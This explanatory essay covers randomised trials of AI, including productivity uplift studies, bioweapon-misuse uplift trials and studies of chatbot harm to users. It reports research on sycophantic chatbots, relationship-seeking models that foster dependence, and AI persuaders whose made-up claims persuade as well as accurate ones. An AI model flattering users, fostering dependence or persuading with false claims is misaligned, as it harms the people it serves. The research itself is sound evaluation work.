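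Other problems damaged the comparison itself. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task when the coin flip assigned it to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks in only one condition, the tasks finished in the two conditions are no longer comparable. Programmers also had trouble reporting their time when they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

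METR now thinks that AI probably speeds up these programmers more than it did in early 2025, and that the new estimates are likely to be lower bounds. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The estimates could plausibly be too low, since the missing people and tasks are those with the most to gain from AI. But the claim that they are lower bounds is partly a judgement based on interviews, and unreliable time reports could bias the result in either direction.

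METR proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, which could improve compliance. It also proposed giving everyone the same fixed task, which would stop participants from choosing what to submit but make the experiment less realistic. Randomising programmers instead of tasks would also reduce this selection, but METR expects it to make refusals worse and to give less statistical power. METR also plans to use observational data, better questionnaires and tests of AI agents working alone.

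Questionnaires are cheap, but they again depend on what people believe about AI's effects. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, while median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives tentative reasons to think these answers are too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any subgroup.

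### Is a group without AI still possible?

Researchers can still keep some people from using AI when studying some outcomes. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad*, an Argentine news report, describes a trial from mid-2026 by researchers at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning them to abstain for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and recorded violations. Among those who finished the 14-day abstention, 81% complied. The researchers were mainly interested in loneliness, but they also detected no change in daily working time.

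This experiment has the same kinds of weaknesses as METR's trial. It included only people willing to give up AI for money, and a browser extension can't detect what they do on other devices. One in five participants did not complete the final survey. The completion rate was 85.9% among those who gave up AI for two weeks and 74.3% among those who gave it up for a day, and a gap that large could bias the comparison.

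Paying people can overcome some of their reluctance to work without AI, but the amount needed is rising. METR asked survey respondents how much they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the question was hypothetical. It suggests making the question real by giving respondents some chance of actually losing access for a month. This could include some of the keen users whom the second trial lost, if the researchers could afford to compensate them.

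Comparison with a group that has no AI is still the only direct way to measure the total effect of having AI, so it is worth the trouble when researchers want to know that effect. It is less relevant to an office where everybody will use some model whatever the study finds. Researchers can ask a narrower question there that doesn't require anyone to give up AI.

A study can give the comparison group an older model instead of no AI, which removes the main reason people refuse to take part. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8. But the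 pilot used one task, and the speed-up may depend on which result is used to compare the groups. If progress with Opus 4.6 had nearly stopped by the eighth hour, a slightly better result with Fable 5 would look like a large saving of time.

Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a large cumulative change. One of Paskov's interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. If five successive releases each add 3 points, each trial shows a gain of only 3 points, although the total gain is 15. Keeping one old model as a fixed reference would help, if it remains available.

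In an *encouragement design*, researchers randomly offer some people a free subscription or training, and everyone remains free to use AI or not. Suppose the offer raises use from 60% to 80% and the average score by 2 points. The complier effect, which is the effect of AI on people who use it only because of the offer, is then 2 / 0.2 = 10 points. Nobody has to abstain, but because the offer raises use by only 20 percentage points, the study needs 1 / 0.2² = 25 times as many people as a trial with perfect compliance and the same effect of use. Offering training may also bias the estimate, because training may improve people's work even if they never open the model, and the formula would count that improvement as an effect of AI.

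**Withholding one feature.** Researchers can give everyone the same assistant and randomly switch off a single feature, such as web search or memory of earlier conversations. A company can do this cheaply within its own product, and users are less likely to refuse than if they lost the whole assistant. Users who want the missing feature can still contaminate the comparison by opening a rival product. The experiment measures the feature's effect when people have all the others, so adding up the separate effects generally won't give the effect of the whole assistant. For example, if web search and memory can each supply the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both makes the assistant noticeably worse.

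## Can a trial show that a model helps people do dangerous things?

Researchers can't recruit terrorists or let anybody build a weapon, so a trial of misuse needs substitutes for both the attacker and the attack. The designers first write a *threat model*, which describes who might attack, with what skills and resources, and where a language model might help. They then recruit participants to do a *proxy task*, which is harmless but requires some of the same skills as the attack. One group can use the model, while a control group works without it. Before the trial, the designers also choose a *decision threshold*, the result that would lead the developer to add safeguards or delay a release.

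*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In most of its scenarios, the attacker was a lone extremist with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. The participants standing in for the attacker generally had a little college-level training in the relevant science. They wrote plans, and experts graded them.

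Asking participants to write a plan tests their knowledge, but an attack may also take practical skill. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recommend practical tasks that stay safe when a novice makes mistakes and that few people in the control arm can finish. They also recommend that the task fit the threat model, divide into stages, and produce results that an instrument can measure.

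Models can greatly improve novices' performance on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' performance about fourfold on one test, the largest gain in the study. Novices with models beat experts on several tests, although models alone often did better than the novices using them. These results don't show whether novices could do the work in a laboratory.

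### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help a novice rather than how much help the public products would allow.

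Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically separate, so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. Participants received goals but no instructions. The primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

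Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that difference was significant. But selecting people by attendance can bring back selection bias, and the team did not correct for testing several tasks.

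Hong's team combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which assumes that the effects are similar across tasks and uses the results of each task to refine the estimates for the others. They estimated that people with language models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of some benefit was 85.5%. This is a reasonable summary of weak evidence, but it depends on that assumption and on a method the team chose after seeing the results.

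The chat records suggest why strong models helped so little. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Two-fifths of the people in the model arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

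### What 5.2% against 6.6% rules out

A non-significant result may be consistent with a large effect as well as with no effect. Hong and colleagues report that the success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The number of people a trial needs in each arm is approximately

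n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two arms. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial needs

n = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 317

people per arm, about four times as many as Hong's team had. The team used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and reduces the requirement to about 250. By the team's own calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

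The sample size had looked adequate because the planners expected more people to succeed.

| Completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Under the planners' assumption, 75 people per arm would have given 90% power. When success is rare, the comparison depends on the few people who succeed. If the control rate had been 3.3%, detecting a doubling would have taken about 670 people per arm. A very hard proxy task, like those Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend, is therefore useful only if the model might help a lot. For example, detecting a rise from 1% to 21% takes about 35 people per arm.

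Researchers who want to show that an effect is small can use an *equivalence test*. They choose a margin beforehand, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and claim equivalence only if the confidence interval lies within it. For misuse, only the upper limit matters, because a model that makes attackers less capable is not a danger. An uninformative trial fails this test because its confidence interval is too wide, whereas in an ordinary significance test its non-significant result can be mistaken for evidence that the model is safe.

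If both true success rates are 6.6%, the number of people needed per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of δ is

n = (1.64 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.066 × 0.934 / δ².

An equivalence test needs about 76 people per arm for a margin of 10 percentage points, 305 for 5 points, and 1,900 for 2 points. Hong's trial was large enough for the 10-point margin. The upper 95% limit on the gain is about 5 points, so the data count against the 21.6-point gain that the planners assumed. But the team set no equivalence margin in advance, and 10 points would be generous. Success could rise from 6.6% to 16.6%, two and a half times as high, and the change would still count as unimportant.

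The choice of margin depends on how much harm a given gain would cause, and a laboratory trial can't measure that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which models multiplied success by five. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is opinion, but anyone who sets a margin has to make a similar estimate.

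### Counting steps as well as successes

On the primary outcome, 144 of the 153 participants got the same score, whether they gave up on the first day or failed at the last step. A graded outcome records partial progress. Hong's team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model arm had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. The team used an *ordinal* analysis, which compares how far people got, to estimate the probability that the models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

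Trials that measure graded outcomes, such as the number of steps completed, can need far fewer people. If a model raises the average number of steps completed by half a standard deviation, a trial with about 63 people per arm has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Time to success is another graded outcome. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only people who finish one step can reach the next, and the same people attempted several tasks, so the 22 comparisons are far from independent. The team also devised this analysis after the trial. Progress may not lead to success either, since an attacker who gets stuck at the second-last step has no weapon, and the one step where the model arm fell behind was the final completion of DNA assembly. But eight weeks is short, and someone who gets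 further in that time may be more likely to finish eventually.

Results from later tasks were harder to interpret because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus. If the models helped weaker students pass the first task, the two arms no longer contained comparable people at the next one. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend letting everyone attempt every stage, even after failing the one before, which keeps the arms comparable. This design doesn't measure whether someone could complete the whole sequence alone, so researchers may need to record that as well as success at each stage.

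### Describing behaviour or testing hypotheses

Romero-Severson's team based its advice on a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. None had worked in a biology laboratory. All ten attempted a harmless three-day task, five using only the internet and five also using ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT group finished it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet group and four in the ChatGPT group. Staff had helped people who got stuck.

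The team argues that uplift studies should not rely on formal hypothesis tests, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and uplift is too hard to measure. It also thinks that regulators and designers do not currently need a single go or no-go answer. It would rather have researchers watch closely how people use a model and where they go wrong. For example, in an early version of the pilot, ChatGPT repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The team took this as a hint that a model could be made safer by refusing to give instructions for operating particular laboratory equipment.

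The case against testing is weaker than the case for observation. Randomisation and a large enough sample can account for differences in aptitude and motivation, and developers do face a go or no-go decision about releasing a model. Observation without a fair comparison can also mislead. Four successes among five ChatGPT users would look like strong uplift to anyone who didn't know that three of the five people without ChatGPT also succeeded.

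The team's suggested sample size has the same limitation. They propose a treatment group about as large as the inverse of the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure, so 100 people if that probability is 1%. A group of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one case of something that happens to one person in 100. That helps to spot rare behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the model makes it more common.

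Gupta and colleagues ran a trial with 527 participants and set the thresholds for a material gain before collecting data. One group wrote an attack plan with a model, another wrote one without it, and a third wrote one without it and then revised it with the model on a second day. A gain counted as material only if, for both new and revised plans, it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and was at least 10% of the scoring scale. Only the radiological plans met these conditions. The developer then changed the model's training and content filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that the revised model fell below the thresholds.

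These rules protect better against false alarms than against missed dangers. Suppose a model raises scores by half a standard deviation, and researchers compare 45 people who have it with 92 who don't. They have a 78% chance of detecting the gain in a single test, but only a 39% chance after a standard correction for 20 comparisons. The gain must also pass the test on revised plans. For a dangerous capability, missing a real effect is probably the worse mistake. An equivalence test with the same 10% margin would require evidence that the gain is small before the model could pass.

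Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the comparison of revised plans also cannot show whether a second day of thinking would have improved them anyway.

A single study can include both a test and detailed observation. Hong's team had one primary outcome and also kept chat logs, search histories and records of each step. The two camps' long-term plans both combine large studies with benchmarks. Romero-Severson and colleagues want occasional large studies to find where uplift occurs, then cheaper benchmarks based on the findings. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of Hong's trial, proposes large trials about every six months to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Righetti considers the shortage of people able to run such trials a bigger obstacle than the money.

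### Small trials in system cards

Human uplift trials test whether a model helps people do dangerous things. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, which had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two trials with PhD-level biologists. In one, participants had 16 hours to write a full protocol for producing a difficult virus. Experts checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would have made the whole protocol fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the 6 people with only the internet. Conditions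 differed somewhat between the trials of different models, so some of the gap between models may have other causes.

Anthropic's threshold here was an average of fewer than 1.8 failures in the group with the model. It is based on how well people do with the model, not how much they improve by using it. This makes sense because even a large improvement may be harmless if the plan remains hopeless, while a small one could be disastrous if the plan was already nearly workable. Researchers still need the comparison group to tell whether the model caused the result.

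In the other trial, ten participants used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model's help. The trial had no control group, and zero successes among ten people is consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%. Anthropic considered the result alongside expert red-teaming and automated tests, and concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

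Two months later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 again placed the models below that threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. As a model approaches a threshold, a trial with ten people per arm becomes less useful, because the developer needs to detect smaller differences.

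### From recruits to attackers

Each trial tests only one or a few routes to causing harm. Hong's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of supplies, so the trial couldn't show whether a model helps someone obtain materials or set up a laboratory in secret. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on others. A positive result is easier to interpret, since uplift on one dangerous route may be enough to justify a safeguard.

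The people in these trials also differ from attackers. Students and contractors work for pay over days or weeks, while a determined attacker might persist for years. Paying participants more could make them try harder, but Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that it might also attract people who care mainly about the money. Attackers may also be unusually capable. If only the most capable tenth of novices would ever be dangerous, the model arm of Hong's trial contained about eight such people. That is too few to estimate the model's effect on them, and an average over all participants could hide a large benefit to them.

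People's skill with language models is also growing. Hong's participants had four hours of training, and many may not have learned to get the best from the models. One of Paskov's interviewees distinguished how well people use a model today from how well they might use it a few years after release. Developers need to know the second, but a trial of untrained novices mostly measures the first. Adding an arm of people with weeks of practice with the model would partly address this. Righetti adds that outsiders can take months to build tools that make a model more useful. He therefore recommends relying on periodic trials only where the developer can still tighten the safeguards after release, which excludes models whose files anyone can download and keep.

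Secrecy makes the published results hard to judge. One of Paskov's interviewees complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week. Some details should stay private, because an account of exactly where people failed could help an attacker. But developers could publish the number of participants, the time allowed, the resources available to the control arm, the decision threshold, and the estimated effect with its uncertainty interval, without describing the task in detail.

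## Can a trial show that a model harms its users?

A chatbot can harm the person who uses it, for example by deepening their loneliness, making them dependent on it or talking them out of an apology they owe. A trial can detect such harm in the same way as a benefit, by comparing randomly assigned groups. But harm is harder to detect because it may be slow, rare, confined to a few vulnerable people, or pleasant at the time.

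Suppose a chatbot doubles the yearly risk of a serious mental health crisis from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. A trial would need about 23,500 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Harm that affects only a few vulnerable users is about as hard to detect. If a chatbot lowers the wellbeing of 5% of users by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest, the average falls by only 0.025 standard deviations. Detecting that takes about 25,000 people per arm, although 63 per arm would be enough if researchers could recruit only the vulnerable users.

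Users' ratings may also be a misleading measure of harm. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who discussed their opinions with an AI rated an objective version lower than the baseline version on a five-point scale, by 0.78 points for respect and 0.52 points for trust. If a trial measured only satisfaction, a harmful change could therefore look like an improvement.

A lack of resources is another obstacle. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The researchers agreed that studies with human participants were valuable but said they lacked the time, money and access to participants needed to run them.

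### Deciding in advance what counts as harm

The *primary harm outcome* is the one measure of harm that decides the trial's main result. Researchers choose it before they see any data, because a trial that measures many kinds of distress is likely to find an apparent harm in at least one of them by chance. For a companion chatbot, the outcome could be loneliness after three months.

An *adverse event* is any harmful event a participant experiences during the trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. In a chatbot trial, it could be a panic attack, an episode of self-harm, or a decision to stop taking prescribed medicine. A single case rarely shows whether the chatbot was responsible, so researchers compare the number of events in each arm.

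A *non-inferiority margin* is the largest worsening that researchers would accept. As with the equivalence margin for misuse trials, the whole confidence interval must lie on the safe side of it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, measured loneliness with eight questions scored from 1 to 4, and the average score had a standard deviation of 0.77. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new chatbot raises this score by less than 0.1 compared with the old one. If there is truly no difference, an 80% chance of success requires

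n = (1.64 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.77² / 0.1² ≈ 729

people per arm. Adjusting for each person's loneliness at the start reduces this to about 263 if the starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.8.

An average increase of 0.1 could mean that four in five users moved one of their eight answers by one step, or that 5% of users rose by two points, which would be very serious for them. A trial therefore needs a limit on severe cases as well as on the average.

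Contamination is especially dangerous here because it makes a harmful product look safe. If a chatbot raises loneliness by 0.15 points but use differs by only 60 percentage points between the arms, the expected difference in loneliness is 0.09 points, and with enough participants the chatbot would pass the safety test.

A *stopping rule* is a condition, set before the trial begins, for ending it early or removing a participant. For example, if someone writes about suicide, the software could end the session and alert a clinician. A rule for the whole trial could use the count of serious adverse events. If two equally large arms have the same risk, the chance that the first six events all occur in the chatbot arm is 1 in 64, and an independent committee might stop the trial at that point. Repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% significance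 threshold, about 14% of trials with no real difference between the arms would show a significant one at some point, so committees usually require stronger evidence at each check.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang's team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They did not randomise how long people chatted, and participants' daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes.

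After adjustment for time spent chatting, people in the two voice groups ended the month 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users. They were also 0.07 to 0.11 points less dependent, on a scale from 1 to 5. People given personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent. These differences are tiny, since 0.04 points of loneliness is about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

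Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier than using no chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could have caused this. The final analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The team excluded people who skipped the daily task three days in a row, so anyone who stopped because the chatbot upset them would be missing from the results.

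### Heavy use and loneliness

Fang's team also found that people who chatted longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The team calls this a correlation in the abstract, but writes in a heading that daily usage "impacts" loneliness. Although the trial was randomised, nobody was assigned to heavy or light use, so this result does not establish that longer use caused the differences.

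The invented example below shows how the correlation could arise even if the chatbot had no effect on loneliness. In each arm, a third of the people have a bad month, perhaps because a relationship ends. They become lonelier and chat more. People in the voice arm chat two minutes longer than similar people in the text arm.

| | Text: minutes a day | Text: final loneliness | Voice: minutes a day | Voice: final loneliness |
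|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month (two-thirds) | 4 | 2.0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Bad month (one-third) | 10 | 2.8 | 12 | 2.8 |
| Average | 6 | 2.27 | 8 | 2.27 |

The randomised comparison correctly shows no difference in loneliness between text and voice. Within each arm, however, heavy users are 0.8 points lonelier than light users. Adjusting for initial loneliness doesn't remove this gap, because the bad month began after the first survey.

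Adjusting for time spent chatting also biases the comparison between the arms, because that time is partly a result of the assignment, unlike the forecasts that METR adjusted for. In the example, each extra minute goes with 0.13 points more loneliness, and voice users chat for two minutes longer. Holding time constant in a regression would therefore make voice appear to reduce loneliness by 0.27 points, when it has no effect. The same bias could explain part of the voice advantage in Fang's trial, where voice users averaged 5.56 or 6.16 minutes a day and text users 4.35.

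To find out whether longer use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomise how long people use the model. They could assign daily limits of 10, 30 or 60 minutes, or send break reminders to a random half of users and analyse the trial as an encouragement design.

### Five doses of friendliness

A *dose-response* trial randomly assigns people to different amounts of a treatment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot's replies encouraged a relationship with the user. They used a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its output in a chosen direction. They trained the vector on pairs of warm and cool replies, then applied it to Llama-3.1-70B at five strengths from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), with 0 leaving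 the model unchanged.

A system prompt could also make a chatbot warmer, but users can override its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style midway through a conversation, prompted models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than 0.25 for strongly steered models.

The main trial had 2,028 UK adults, who chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomised the topic (emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet relationship-seeking versions made people 6 points sadder about the end of each week's conversations, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

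Both effects peaked at a strength of about 0.5, so comparing only the unchanged model with the warmest one would have missed the peak. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at a strength of 0.28.

After four weeks, the difference in emotional health between people who used a relationship-seeking version of the model and those who used a relationship-avoiding version was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). This would satisfy a non-inferiority margin of 0.1, but any harm that both versions caused equally would not show up in the comparison.

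The randomised topic affected emotional health, which ended 0.06 standard deviations lower among people who discussed emotional matters than among those who discussed policy. To see whether the emotional conversations did harm or the policy ones did good, the team compared both groups with 1,506 people in a second study, who had one session and returned about a month later. The emotional group ended about level with these people, and the policy group ended higher. This suggests that the policy conversations did good rather than that the emotional ones did harm, but the team didn't randomise people between the two studies, so other differences could explain the result.

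Kirk's team also looked for people who grew sadder at parting while liking the chatbot less, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependency, though it is not a clinical diagnosis. They report a *number needed to harm* of 23, meaning that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. This number is 1 divided by the difference in risk, so the difference is about 4 percentage points. When the relationship-seeking chatbot was combined with emotional topics, the number fell to 11. The differences between arms are randomised results, but the overall share of people with the pattern, 23%, is harder to interpret, because about a quarter of people would show it even if the trends in liking and sadness were unrelated noise.

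The steering vector changed how excessively the model agreed with users as well as how friendly it was. In the team's tests, the model's score for excessive agreement rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of excessive agreement.

### When the chatbot takes your side

Researchers call excessive agreement with the user *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 people in total, that randomised whether the AI was sycophantic. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either supported or criticised them. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic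 chatbot.

After the live conversations, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves, on a seven-point scale, about 1 point more in the right. They were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship (95% interval 0.22 to 0.75). They also rated the chatbot's replies as better and trusted it more.

Unwillingness to apologise is harmful only if the person owes an apology, and in the live conversations the researchers heard only one side of the story. The experiment also measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they did. A two-arm trial can't show which chatbot changed people's intentions, because a chatbot that urges people to see the other side could create the same gap between the groups as one that flatters them.

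Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed this last problem with more arms. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. People in the chatbot arms discussed personal matters with their chatbot every other day. The group without a chatbot also went without the attention and novelty of regular conversations. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* that this kind of mismatch can bias a trial. A placebo chatbot might reduce it.

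People who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their social interactions than those who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7. They did not spend detectably less time with others. The team had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the satisfaction result needs confirmation.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute 41% of the drop in satisfaction to a narrower gap between how well people felt understood by the chatbot and by other humans. The team randomised the chatbot's style but couldn't randomise how understood people felt, so this explanation is based on observational data. Disappointment with friends could make those friends seem less understanding, which would also narrow the gap.

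In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. A developer that relies on users' preferences could therefore make its product more sycophantic. This risk became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Software randomly assigned each person to a text conversation with a persuasive AI, a human persuader, or an AI discussing a neutral topic. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

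Debaters shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with the neutral conversation, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers by 7 pence.

The team also randomised how fast the AI could write. When it had to send short messages at a human pace, it was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The researchers think AI normally wins by making more factual claims. It made about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. The number of claims was closely correlated with persuasiveness across 13 conditions, but the team never randomised it separately. Slowing the AI changed message length, delay and the number of claims all at once, so the experiment can't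 show which of them mattered.

These experiments measured influence, which may be good or bad. A donation to a children's charity is not a harm, and a changed opinion may be better informed than the old one. To test for harm, a trial would need to measure an outcome such as false beliefs or money lost to a simulated fraud. Some concern is warranted, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People were also largely unable to tell when their partner had made things up.

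A trial's result also depends on when the effect is measured. When the team surveyed participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again after five to ten months, and AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, the team could no longer detect an effect on a new donation. The follow-up wasn't pre-registered, but it suggests most of the effect of a single conversation fades. Repeated conversations could have a more lasting effect.

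### When may researchers randomise exposure?

Researchers can't ethically assign people to something they expect to cause serious injury. It would be indefensible, for example, to assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot designed to make them dependent. Researchers can defend randomising exposure when informed people disagree about whether it is harmful, any likely harm is mild and reversible, and participants face little more risk than in ordinary life. There was a good case that Kirk's trial met the last condition, since 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year.

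Researchers usually exclude people at high risk, such as those with recent suicidal thoughts or psychosis. They can also limit what participants discuss, as Cheng and colleagues did by choosing relatively low-stakes conflicts to reduce distress.

Consent is difficult because participants may answer differently if they know which effect the researchers expect. Researchers can withhold the hypothesis until the end, but they should still disclose foreseeable risks and say who will read the conversations. Fang's team obtained explicit consent to analyse the chats, and OpenAI removed identifying details before passing the chats to MIT.

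Researchers have to monitor participants for harm during the trial. Fang's team checked for extreme daily use, found none, and listed mental health resources in every survey. Kirk's participants had a "Report Harm" button in every conversation and pressed it only for technical problems. That is reassuring about sudden distress, but people may not report a slow harm that feels pleasant. Of Kirk's participants, 93.2% said they enjoyed the study, which is weak evidence of safety for the same reason.

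When a trial ends, researchers explain the study and try to undo any harm. Kirk's team gave participants educational material each week and, at the end, a longer explanation with advice on relationships with AI. After a persuasion trial, the debriefing should also correct any false claims that participants heard. If every arm receives the same advice during a trial, the comparison remains fair, but the advice may make the measured harm smaller than it would be in ordinary use.

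### The people whom trials leave out

Trials that exclude people at risk leave out those a chatbot is most likely to harm. We can't infer much about a teenager in crisis from a reassuring result in healthy adults, but a company could still advertise that result as evidence of safety. Cheng's team argues that anyone can be susceptible to sycophancy, because adjusting for personality and other traits barely changed its average effect. But the average can stay stable even if some people are affected more than others, and the experiments avoided high-stakes conflicts.

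Trials can partly answer this question by randomising protection instead of exposure. Everyone keeps the product they already use, and a random half also get a safeguard, such as a break reminder or faster referral to a crisis line. People at risk can take part because the trial doesn't add to their exposure. The trial measures how much harm the safeguard prevents, but the product could still be harmful even if the safeguard prevents none. Safeguards can also cause harm. In Kirk's trial, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions, so making a chatbot colder might hurt some users.

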